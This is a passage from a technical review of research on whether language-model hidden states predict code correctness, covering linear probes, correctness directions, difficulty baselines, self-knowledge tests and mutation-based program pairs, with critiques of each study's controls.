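| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 38.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 50.3% | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

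On HumanEval, it was:

| Model | Likelihood | Stated confidence | True or False | Direction: same benchmark | Direction: MBPP+ | Direction: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21.3% | 40.6% | 15.3% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 36.8% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 60.7% | 39.6% | 63.0% |
| CodeLlama | 21.3% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 41.4% | 32.2% | 25.5% |
| OpenCoder | 36.5% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 44.0% | 35.1% | 47.8% |

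With pairs from the same benchmark, the direction was right on 50% to 56% of the BigCodeBench problems and 41% to 61% of the HumanEval ones, compared with 25% for guessing. It beat the likelihood and both confidence measures for every model. Because the choice is always between programs for the same problem, the direction's accuracy can't come from differences in difficulty between problems.

Directions from MBPP+ did worse in all eight comparisons, although most stayed above 25%. The synthetic directions were inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-Coder, they gave the best result on HumanEval (63.0%) and the worst on BigCodeBench (12.2%).

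Choosing the layer is part of the problem, since the synthetic data provided only five validation pairs at a time. Qwen2.5-Coder would have scored 39.4% instead of 12.2% with the layer that worked best on the test problems. The choice also mattered with pairs from the same benchmark. OpenCoder scored 44.0% on HumanEval with the layer chosen in advance, but could have reached 56.5% with the best layer.

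### Correct programs and reference solutions

In both the four-choice sets and the pairs from the same benchmark, every correct program is a reference solution and a model wrote every incorrect one, so the direction may separate programs by author instead of by correctness.

This is an inference from the datasets' design, and the four-choice experiment can't rule it out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where the programs came from may affect how well directions transfer. They also leave open whether the direction reflects the logic of the code or surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

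The very low likelihood scores on BigCodeBench suggest that the models do distinguish reference solutions from the other programs. A useful check would be to always pick the least likely of the four programs. If that worked as well as the direction, much of the direction's success could come from how unusual the reference solutions are.

The synthetic pairs provide a partial test, because the same Llama model wrote the correct and the incorrect program in each pair, so a direction from these pairs can't reflect the difference between reference solutions and model-written code. On BigCodeBench, the synthetic directions were only 12% to 33% accurate, compared with 50% to 56% for the direction from BigCodeBench pairs. This fits the idea that the higher scores came largely from recognising reference solutions. But each synthetic direction also came from just five pairs, and the tasks were probably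 much easier than those in BigCodeBench.

On HumanEval, however, the synthetic directions for Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder did slightly better than those from HumanEval pairs, so finding a useful direction in those cases did not require recognising reference solutions.

### Ranking a model's own programs

A stronger test is to use the direction to choose among programs from a single model. Ribeiro and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem at temperature 1, ranked them by score and ran the tests on the results. They used no reference solutions.

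They also trained RankEF, an existing ranking method, for comparison. It needs a separate model trained on the test results of thousands of programs, and this training took over 170 hours of computing time.

The table shows the share of HumanEval problems for which the top-ranked program passed. The second column gives the share when the model wrote only one program per problem at temperature 0.2, where a model mostly picks its most likely tokens.

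| Model | One program at temperature 0.2 | Random choice from ten | Likelihood | Direction: HumanEval | Direction: MBPP+ | Direction: synthetic | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.1% | 64.5% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 28.1% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| CodeLlama | 41.3% | 35.5% | 39.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
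| OpenCoder | 78.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| Average | 59.9% | 53.7% | 57.5% | 56.4% | 41.1% | 59.5% | 56.6% |

The direction from HumanEval pairs did better than random choice on average, but slightly worse than likelihood. The synthetic direction was the best way to rank the ten programs, mostly because of Qwen2.5-Coder, but on average it did only about as well as writing a single program at temperature 0.2. The MBPP+ direction was far worse than random for Qwen2.5-Coder, so it mostly favoured failing programs.

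The BigCodeBench results are more damaging to the four-choice experiment. This table compares the two tests for the direction from BigCodeBench pairs:

| Model | Picks the reference from four programs | Picks a passing program from the model's own ten | Random choice from the same ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama | 50.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
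| OpenCoder | 56.3% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

Ranking programs by the direction identified the reference solution about twice as often as guessing would, but was no better than random for finding a passing program among the model's own. Over all four models, the top-ranked program passed for 51 of 1,468 model–problem combinations, compared with 68 for a random choice. Passing programs are so rare on these problems that the shortfall may be due to chance. But a direction that mainly tracked correctness should have beaten random choice at least slightly, so the four-choice scores on BigCodeBench are probably due in large part to the difference between reference solutions and model-written code.

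The synthetic direction did a little better on BigCodeBench. Its first choice passed 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.6% for a random choice and 5.4% for RankEF.

Ribeiro and colleagues report much larger improvements in their summary. On BigCodeBench, their best direction improves on the baseline, a single program generated at temperature 0.2, by 51.1% on average, and random choice improves on it by 32.5%. A random choice from ten programs can't beat the baseline by that much when only the first choice counts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, random choice solves 5.7% of the problems, compared with 7.4% for the baseline.

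The figures must therefore include results where a ranking gets more than one try. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any of the top two, three, four or five programs passed, and the 32.5% is probably an average over these cases. Even a random order solves more problems with five tries than the baseline does with one. It is fairer to compare the direction with a random order that gets the same number of tries, and the best direction solved roughly 14% more problems on that comparison (1.511 / 1.325 ≈ 1.14).

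On HumanEval, the corresponding improvements over the baseline were 21.3% for the best direction and 17.7% for RankEF, so the direction solved about 3% more problems. Few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant. The direction's main advantage over RankEF is that it needs only a few pairs of programs and a few seconds of computation.

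## Predicting correctness when the implementation is left out

A classifier that reads a finished program also reads the problem, so its accuracy may come from either one. Leaving the program out shows how much the problem alone contributes. The prompt stops after the problem statement, and the researcher records the hidden state there. The model then writes its program, and tests on that program determine the pass/fail label. Because no code exists when the hidden state is recorded, a probe on it can only use the problem and whatever the hidden state contains about the model's chance of solving it.

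Such a probe gives every candidate for a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5. Its pooled AUROC can still be high. In the earlier example, a score based only on the prompt reached 0.90, the highest possible without the code. Campos and colleagues measured a similar 0.891 at the last prompt token for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and 0.886 for a probe that also read the code. For gpt-oss-20b, however, the probe that also read the code did better, at 0.851 compared with 0.720.

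Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) is the same kind of prediction, except that they trained the model to produce it as an output.

### The Redwood dataset: omitted test results

A dataset can also keep the code and leave out the test results. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built one for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). It is one of four text datasets for testing whether a method can detect when the measurements of an outcome look good but the outcome is bad. Here, the good outcome is a correct function, and the measurements are its test results.

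Every example contains a problem description, 5 to 10 tests and a Python function, which may be correct or incorrect. One line per test follows the function, with the word "omit" in place of the result. In this dataset, "omit" therefore means that the test result is withheld, not that the code is missing.

The most interesting examples are false passes. Roger and colleagues illustrate them with a function that should add x and y but returns `2 * x`. It passes both of its tests, which check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

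The problems come from APPS, MBPP and a set of 38,215 easier problems that a language model wrote in the style of MBPP. The correct functions for APPS and MBPP are the benchmarks' own solutions. GPT-4 wrote those for the generated problems, with an estimated error rate below 5%. A language model wrote the incorrect functions, which were meant to fail some tests but not all, for instance by mishandling an edge case. For some of the tests, a model generated the inputs, and the expected outputs came from the solution.

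Roger and colleagues divide the examples into a trusted and an untrusted part. In the trusted part, the test results always match the function's true correctness. It consists of functions of at most four lines, without any incorrect ones that pass some of their tests. The untrusted part includes functions whose test results are misleading, and a method may not use the true labels there during training. The training set has 113,560 examples, 10% of them trusted:

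| Function | Tests passed | Share of trusted part | Share of untrusted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All | 80% | 40% |
| Incorrect | All | 0% | 5% |
| Incorrect | Some | 0% | 45% |
| Incorrect | None | 20% | 10% |

The validation set has 11,706 examples. A much larger share of them (40%) are incorrect functions that pass all their tests, because the main measure is the AUROC for distinguishing these from correct functions that also pass all their tests.

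Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned CodeGen 2B, a small code model, to predict the test results. The main text gives an AUROC of 0.77 for single tests and 0.80 for whether a function passes all of them, while an appendix gives 0.82 and 0.73 for the same model. They then tried several ways of turning this model into a detector of incorrect functions without using the true labels. None beat the simplest baselines, and all scored well below a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues think the scores were low mainly because the task was hard for the model. They originally used only APPS and MBPP problems, but even a fine-tuned 16-billion-parameter model struggled to predict the test results for these.

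### A probe on the last prompt token

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* omits the code. Its author ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, on 444 LiveCodeBench problems from all three difficulty levels. The author saved the hidden state of each prompt's last token at layers 29 to 36. The model then generated one program per problem, of which 178 passed and 266 failed.

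Before training the probe, the author rescaled each number in the hidden states and applied principal component analysis, which replaces the 2,560 numbers with a smaller set that keeps 95% of their variation. The probe itself is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. With eight layers and five penalty strengths to choose from, there are 40 versions of it. Reporting whichever version did best on the test problems would overstate its accuracy, so the author used nested cross-validation:

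1. Set aside a random 20% of the problems for testing.
2. Divide the other 80% into five parts. Train each of the 40 versions on four parts and score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once for scoring.
3. Retrain the version with the best average score on the whole 80%.
4. Test it once on the 20% from step 1.

The author repeated the procedure with 50 random splits and got an average AUROC of 0.881. The choice of layer made almost no difference. In a separate comparison, the cross-validated AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.878 at all eight layers.

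The paper gives a margin of ±0.008, but this describes only the average over repeated splits of the same 444 problems. A standard formula applied to the 178 passes and 266 failures gives a margin of about ±0.035 for a new sample of problems, which would still leave the result well above chance.

### Residualisation: removing the effect of prompt length

Longer problem statements may describe harder problems, so the probe could be predicting failure from length. To check this, the author used residualisation, which removes the part of each hidden-state number that prompt length can predict.

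For the number hⱼ in position j and a prompt of n tokens, the method fits a straight line on the training problems and keeps what is left over:

rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × n)

Suppose the fitted line for one position gives 1.0 for a 200-token prompt and 2.0 for a 700-token prompt. It then gives 1.6 for a 500-token prompt. If the actual value for that prompt is 1.9, the residual is 0.3. The author did this for all 2,560 positions, trained a new probe on the residuals, and applied the same lines to the test problems. The results were:

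| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state after residualisation | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

Three classifiers more flexible than logistic regression scored no higher than 0.657 using only prompt length, so the simplicity of logistic regression does not explain its low score. The probe therefore uses more than prompt length.

Residualisation removes only the linear effect of the properties the researcher measures. If the hidden state depends on length nonlinearly, some information about length remains. The paper also removes only length, so a probe on the residuals can still use other clues to difficulty in the problem statement, such as its topic, the size limits on the input and the style of the website it came from. The paper does not compare the probe with LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels, which would have been a simple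 check.

### Failures from running out of space

The author limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. An answer that reaches the limit before the program is complete fails the tests, even if the model was on its way to a correct solution. The author does not report how often this happened. Truncation was common for two of the four models in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, even though the limit there was about four times as high.

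Some of the 266 failures may therefore be answers that were cut off at the length limit. The probe may partly be predicting answer length, which can be roughly inferred from the problem statement. Residualising on prompt length does not remove this effect, because a short statement can require a long program. Raising the limit, or labelling truncated answers separately, would show how much this matters.

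A second experiment in the paper fits this explanation. After each failure, the author gave the model its program and the error message and asked for a repair, allowing up to five attempts in total. Only 20 of the 266 failures became passes, 14 of them at the first repair. The experiment was meant to show whether hidden states change in a characteristic way when a repair succeeds, but 14 examples were too few. The same 1,024-token limit applied to every repair, so any problem that needed a longer answer would have failed each time, though a small model may also be bad at repairing its own code.

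### Several models and a word-count baseline

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tested more models, as well as simpler baselines, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). For LiveCodeBench, they label a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passes. They split the problems by date, based on each model's release, to limit contamination. The published split has 458 problems for training, 114 for validation and 341 for testing.

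They recorded hidden states at the last few tokens of the prompt, including the markers that the chat format adds after the user's message. The validation problems determined the layer, the token and the strength of the penalty on large weights. The AUROCs on the test problems were:

| Model | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Prompt length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
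| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 77% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 77% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 79% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The linear probe predicted correctness better than prompt length did for every model, as in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. The margin was large for the weak models and small for gpt-oss-20b. The two Qwen2.5-Coder models solve about one problem in seven, probably the easiest ones, so a probe may only need to recognise an easy problem. The difference between gpt-oss-20b's failures and successes seems harder to detect in advance.

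Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a prompt and give less weight to words that appear in many prompts. This classifier uses no hidden states, so it can learn only which kinds of problem a model tends to solve. Its AUROC on LiveCodeBench was as high as 0.86, and it beat the linear probe in at least one of the six settings. A probe score of 0.8 or 0.9 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording of the problem. The Qwen3-4B experiment has no such baseline, and its score of 0.842 after residualisation is within the range that a TF-IDF classifier can reach for other models.

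### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the probes measure difficulty for the particular model rather than difficulty for people. They tested this on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on secondary school students' results. For each problem, they also estimated a model's success rate from 50 answers, or from 5 for gpt-oss-20b. They trained one probe to predict difficulty for the students and another to predict the model's success rate. They evaluated each probe by the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

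| Model | Probe for student difficulty | Word counts | Probe for model's success rate | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

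The hidden states were better at predicting how hard students found a problem than how often the model itself solved it. The gap grew as gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its hidden states. Part of the decline may simply come from the model's higher accuracy. Majority votes over five answers were right on 84% of these problems with high reasoning, compared with 60% with low reasoning. If a model gets most problems right in all five answers, most success rates are tied at 100%, leaving few differences by which to rank the problems.

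At all three reasoning levels, a probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's own successes and failures was better than the students' difficulty scores at predicting whether the model would solve a problem. This shows that difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students, but not that the model has information about its own ability. The probe could have learned from its training data that, for example, gpt-oss-20b does badly on geometry. Anyone with the same results and the text of the problems could learn that too.

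Lugoloobi and colleagues used predictions of correctness to send each problem in the MATH benchmark to one of two smaller models or to gpt-oss-20b with low, medium or high reasoning. This roughly matched the 92% accuracy of always using high reasoning and cost about 70% less.

### Predicting edits that an agent has not made yet

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus tested whether hidden states at a given step of a coding agent's work predict the results of edits the agent has not yet made to the current code.

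They ran a simple agent with two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. With up to ten runs per task, they collected 22,714 runs and 79,480 edits. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits. After every edit, they tested the project and recorded four yes-or-no properties:

- whether the code parses or compiles
- whether it passes the benchmark's full test suite
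- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether any test that passed at the start now fails

Each label applies until the next edit. The researchers saved the hidden state at every fifth token of the model's own text, about 22 million in all, and trained logistic regression probes at five layers. They put all runs of a task in the same data split.

Probes predicting whether the current code passes the full test suite reached a best AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna, on both benchmarks. When Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Probes trained on one benchmark also predicted the same property on the other, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78 at the best layer.

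To look ahead, they trained a separate probe for each number of steps k, up to 50, to predict the label k steps later. They left out the last 50 steps of every run so that each probe used the same tokens. For Laguna and the full test suite, the approximate AUROCs at the best layer were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

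Silva and colleagues interpret this as a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps, meaning that the hidden states contain information about programs the agent will write later. Their controls do not rule out other explanations.

One possible explanation is that, with so few edits per run, the code is often the same 25 steps later, or may have changed without affecting the test results. A probe that detects only the current state would then also predict the future one. Testing the probes only on cases where the label changes between the two steps would rule this out.

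Task difficulty could also explain why the AUROC levels off above 0.5. The agent's code will pass sooner and more often on an easy task, so a probe that detects easy tasks will beat chance at any distance. Shuffling the labels does not test for this, because it also breaks the link between the labels and difficulty. With up to ten runs per task, the data could be used to compare runs of the same task at the same step, which would hold difficulty fixed.

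The results for the current code have a similar problem. Before the first edit, the bug is still there and the label is "fail", so a probe gains accuracy just by detecting whether the agent has started editing. The agent also runs tests and reads their output, which may show directly whether the code works. Even at the first layer, where the hidden state has had little processing, the AUROC for the full test suite was between 0.59 and 0.66.

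### Self-knowledge or perceived difficulty

When a probe successfully predicts correctness from the prompt alone, the hidden state may reflect whether this particular model will succeed, which would mean the model has some knowledge of its own ability. Alternatively, the hidden state may only describe the problem, and the probe has learned which descriptions go with failure.

Predicting a model's individual strengths and weaknesses does not require self-knowledge. Suppose model A is good at string problems and bad at graph problems, and model B is the reverse. A probe on B's hidden states can learn to predict A's results, because those states also encode whether a problem is about strings or graphs. Self-knowledge has to be information that someone could not work out from the problem and A's past results, such as whether A remembers a solution to this exact problem.

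The test is therefore to predict model A's success from model B's hidden states. If A's own states predict A's success no better than B's do, there is no sign of self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues ran this test on factual questions and mathematics in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded hidden states at the end of each question. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own states, and others used the states of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search and comparison.

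Across all questions, a model's own states did not predict its success consistently better than other models' states did. Gemma's states did have an advantage on factual questions, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, so they probably just contain more information about the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If B's states contain information about B's own success, that information will usually predict A's success too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

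On these questions, a model's own states did better than other models' states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers when the researchers added the states of a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the comparison. It was absent in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. In mathematics, there was no advantage, and on one of the two datasets other models' states usually did better.

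Testing only on disagreements also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so any information in B's states about B's own success leads the probe to the wrong prediction about A. The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but it overstates how much A's states add to what an outsider could know.

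Ashuach and colleagues did not test code but suggest doing so as a next step. A version for LiveCodeBench would need two models of similar strength, several programs from each for every problem, and the hidden states of both at the end of the prompt. Two results already point towards perceived difficulty. Word counts alone predict success on LiveCodeBench fairly well, and Gros and Devanbu's probes on a 0.5-billion-parameter model found faulty lines in a 7-billion-parameter model's programs almost as well as probes on the larger model did. The second result is only indirect evidence because it involved finished code.

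Results for new programming problems may resemble those for mathematics, since solving them depends more on reasoning than on recall. Results for older problems could be closer to those for factual questions if one model has memorised the solutions and another has not. Comparing problems from before and after the models' training would show whether any self-knowledge is just memory of the benchmark.

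The answer also matters in practice, because the router that Lugoloobi and colleagues built runs every candidate model on the prompt to get each one's hidden state. If the probes detect only the difficulty of the problem, one small model could make the predictions for all the candidates.

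## Whether probes respond to the fault itself

A probe that reads finished programs can use any difference between passing and failing ones, including length, style and author. Researchers can test whether it responds to the fault itself by comparing programs that differ only in the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, their August 2026 follow-up to the 2025 study that computed correctness directions from pairs of programs. They first checked how much the results depend on how the direction is computed.

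### 576 ways to compute a direction

The 2025 study always used the first principal component of the differences and always read the last token. The follow-up varied seven things:

- the method: principal components or the mean difference
- the position: the last token, or the average over the tokens of the program
- the prompt for finding the direction: neutral (only the task and the code), concept (which asks about "the amount of correctness") or function (which asks for a correct or an incorrect program)
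- the prompt for testing: neutral or concept
- the source of the pairs: the tested benchmark, MBPP+ or the synthetic tasks
- the tested benchmark: HumanEval or BigCodeBench
- the model: the same four as in 2025

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations.

The mean-difference direction at a given layer is

v = (average hidden state of correct programs) − (average hidden state of incorrect programs)

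and a new program with hidden state h gets the score (h · v) / |v|. Because v always points from incorrect to correct, there is no sign to choose afterwards.

The two methods can give very different directions. In the earlier example with four pairs, the average difference was (4, 0), which is the right direction. The mean-difference method uses this average, while the principal-component method subtracts it first. But the mean difference also keeps anything else that consistently differs between the two groups. If correct programs were also shorter on average, v would mix correctness with length.

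To find out which choices mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in selection accuracy among the choices and their combinations. The results for pairs from the tested benchmark were:

| Choice | Share on BigCodeBench | Best setting | Share on HumanEval | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 14% | Mean difference | 3% | Mean difference |
| Token position | 20% | Average | 6% | Last token |
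| Prompt for finding the direction | 5% | Concept | 1% | Function |
| Prompt for testing | Under 1% | No clear best | 20% | Neutral |
| Combination of the two prompts | 26% | | 7% | |
| Model | 11% | Models agree | 51% | Qwen2.5-Coder |

The mean difference is the only choice that generalises, since it did better on both benchmarks. The best token position depends on the benchmark. With the mean difference and the neutral prompt throughout, the four models scored 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench with the average and 48% to 54% with the last token. On HumanEval, they scored 50% to 64% with the average and 65% to 75% with the last token.

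The prompt used to test a direction also has to suit the prompt used to derive it. On BigCodeBench, mean-difference directions derived from the concept prompt and read at the last token scored 63% to 69% when tested with the concept prompt, but 37% to 55% with the neutral one.

A score of 77% is far above anything in the 2025 study, but it may partly come from recognising reference solutions. The mean difference includes whatever consistently separates reference solutions from models' programs, and an average over all of a program's tokens is likely to reflect its style.

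### Why the original method scores lower here

The 2025 configuration does worse in the new study. On BigCodeBench, it scores 39.6% to 42.7%, compared with 50.3% to 56.3% in 2025. The drop is 8 to 17 points, depending on the model. On HumanEval, the drop is 5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 for CodeLlama and 2 for OpenCoder.

The most likely cause of the drop is the prompt format. The 2025 code joined the instructions, task and program into one plain string. The follow-up builds its prompts from separate parts and, for the neutral prompt, uses the chat format each model learned in training. Ribeiro and colleagues don't attribute the drop to this change. They report reproducing the published accuracies as a check, so an error in the earlier results is unlikely.

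The 2025 configuration is also especially vulnerable to format changes. It finds the direction with the neutral prompt but tests it with the concept prompt, and it reads only the last token, which the format can change. When both steps use the concept prompt, the same method and position score 56% to 63% on BigCodeBench, so the mismatch between prompts lowers the score by more than the whole drop from 2025.

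### The effect of the fitting data

The source of the pairs mattered much more on BigCodeBench than on HumanEval. When Ribeiro and colleagues grouped all the choices into three kinds, the data used to find the direction accounted for 75% of the variation on BigCodeBench but only 18% on HumanEval. The way of computing the direction accounted for 16% on BigCodeBench and 42% on HumanEval, and the model for 9% and 40%.

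On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% with pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and 22% with pairs from the synthetic tasks, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On HumanEval, the corresponding averages were 50%, 43% and 42%. The 75% figure partly reflects which sources were compared, since a source that fails completely adds a lot of variation. Still, the synthetic pairs worked fairly well on HumanEval, though they were no better than guessing on BigCodeBench.

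### Building pairs that differ only in the fault

If unrelated differences between programs weaken the direction, pairs without them should produce a better one. Ribeiro and colleagues built such pairs in four steps. HumanEval/121, the problem about odd numbers at even positions, shows how they work. Its reference solution is equivalent to this program:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and v % 2 == 1)
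```

1. Mutation. A script makes one small edit of one of 20 kinds, such as changing a constant, replacing a comparison or deleting a statement. Here it could replace the first `==` with `!=`:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 != 0 and v % 2 == 1)
```

The script checks types first, so it won't put a minus sign between two strings, which would crash for a trivial reason.

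2. Validation by tests. The researchers run each mutant on the problem's test suite and keep it only if it fails. The mutant above fails on [5, 8, 7, 1], where it returns 1 instead of 12. Replacing the second `==` with `>=` would change nothing, because the remainder is never above 1. That mutant would pass, so they would discard it.

3. Rewriting. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrites each failing mutant without changing its behaviour. A rewrite of the example might be:

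```python
def solution(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if i % 2 != 0 and n % 2 == 1:
            total += n
    return total
```

4. Re-checking. A rewrite can repair the fault by accident or add another one. The researchers therefore run the tests again and keep the rewrite only if it fails in the same way as its mutant.

These steps produced 27,928 failing mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. After the last step, 9,585 rewrites remained for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval, roughly one for every three or four mutants.

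A model that makes the same mistake as the mutant may also write the rest of the program differently from the reference. GPT-3.5 made this mistake on the same problem, according to *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024), which sorts models' coding errors into types. GPT-3.5 wrote a loop over the odd positions with a running total, so its program differs from the reference in almost every token, while the mutant differs in only one.

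### Results on mutants and on real candidates

Ribeiro and colleagues computed mean-difference directions from pairs, each containing a reference solution and a mutant, then tested them on pairs from other problems. The reference solution scored higher than the mutant in 83.3% of the BigCodeBench pairs and 71.6% of the HumanEval pairs.

They then used the same directions on the four-choice sets, where the other three programs are models' failed attempts. The table gives selection accuracy averaged over models, prompts and token positions:

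| Pairs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts, same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions and failed attempts, MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic tasks | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Reference solutions and mutants, same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, with rewritten mutants added | 19.0% | 48.5% |

Isolating the fault did not improve the direction on either benchmark. The direction did about 5 points worse on HumanEval, and on BigCodeBench the mutants' direction did worse than guessing.

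The scores on mutants are pairwise accuracies and those on the four-choice sets are selection accuracies, so they can't be compared directly. By the bounds given earlier, a pairwise accuracy of 71.6% is consistent with a selection accuracy of 15% to 72%, so the 47.6% on HumanEval may involve no loss. A pairwise accuracy of 83.3% is consistent with a selection accuracy of 50% to 83%, so the 19.6% on BigCodeBench is a real failure to transfer.

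Neither the method nor a lack of data explains this failure. Using principal components gave 20.0% on BigCodeBench. Using every mutant instead of one per problem raised accuracy on held-out BigCodeBench pairs to 85.9%, but the direction still scored only 19.1% on the four-choice sets.

### The wrong layer

Part of the failure comes from using mutants to choose which layer to probe. The layer that best separates a solution from its mutants may be a poor one for ranking independent programs. Choosing the layer using a separate part of BigCodeBench's candidates raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. On HumanEval, the same change made almost no difference (47.6% to 48.6%).

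The 32.9% is the fairer figure to compare with 56.7%, because the layer for the direction from failed attempts was also chosen on the benchmark's candidates. The choice of layer therefore accounts for about 13 of the 37 points between the two directions. The mutants' direction does contain some useful information, since 32.9% is above chance. But even with the layer that works best on the test problems, it reaches only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction from failed attempts.

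### Unrealistic faults

The mutation script checks types but not whether a person or model would plausibly make the mistake. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides good evidence that models detect such faults more easily than real ones. Mahmud asked 12 models whether hardware designs written in the language Verilog met their specifications. For 42 designs, the models judged both a real failure by a code-writing model and a mutant with one edit. They wrongly accepted the real failures in 28 of 504 judgments and the mutants in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they have one visibly wrong token, while a model's mistake is in code that the model wrote to look right.

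Earlier bug detectors had a similar problem. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on inserted bugs were over 90% accurate on test sets of the same kind, but that under 10% of their warnings in real projects were correct. The gap between these figures overstates how much inserted bugs differ from real ones, because bugs are also much rarer in real projects than in the test sets. If one function in 200 has a bug, a detector that flags 90% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones will flag 45 faulty and 995 sound functions out of 10,000. Only about 4% of its warnings are then correct, even though the bugs are no harder to find.

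*DeepMutants* (2021) gives more direct evidence, because it varied the kind of inserted bug. Detectors trained on mutations that fit the surrounding code located real bugs better than detectors trained on mutations made by fixed rules. Further training on rule-based mutations raised one score on artificial bugs by nearly 37% but lowered the corresponding score on real bugs by 8%. The extra mutants in Ribeiro and colleagues' study similarly improved accuracy on other mutants but not on real candidates.

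Unrealistic faults can't be the whole explanation, however, because nearly the same set of edits worked on HumanEval. The mix did differ, as the most common edit was deleting a statement on BigCodeBench (31%) and changing a constant on HumanEval (27%). Deleting a statement can leave a name undefined, which is easy to see in the code and unlike most mistakes of strong models. Results for each kind of edit would show whether the difference in mix matters.

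Language models can write more realistic faults. Members of the same group had one insert errors into HumanEval and BigCodeBench solutions for an earlier dataset of 1,217 pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues chose fixed rules for the new study because some of the model's errors were mislabeled, but they suggest model-written faults as a next step.

### Two different properties

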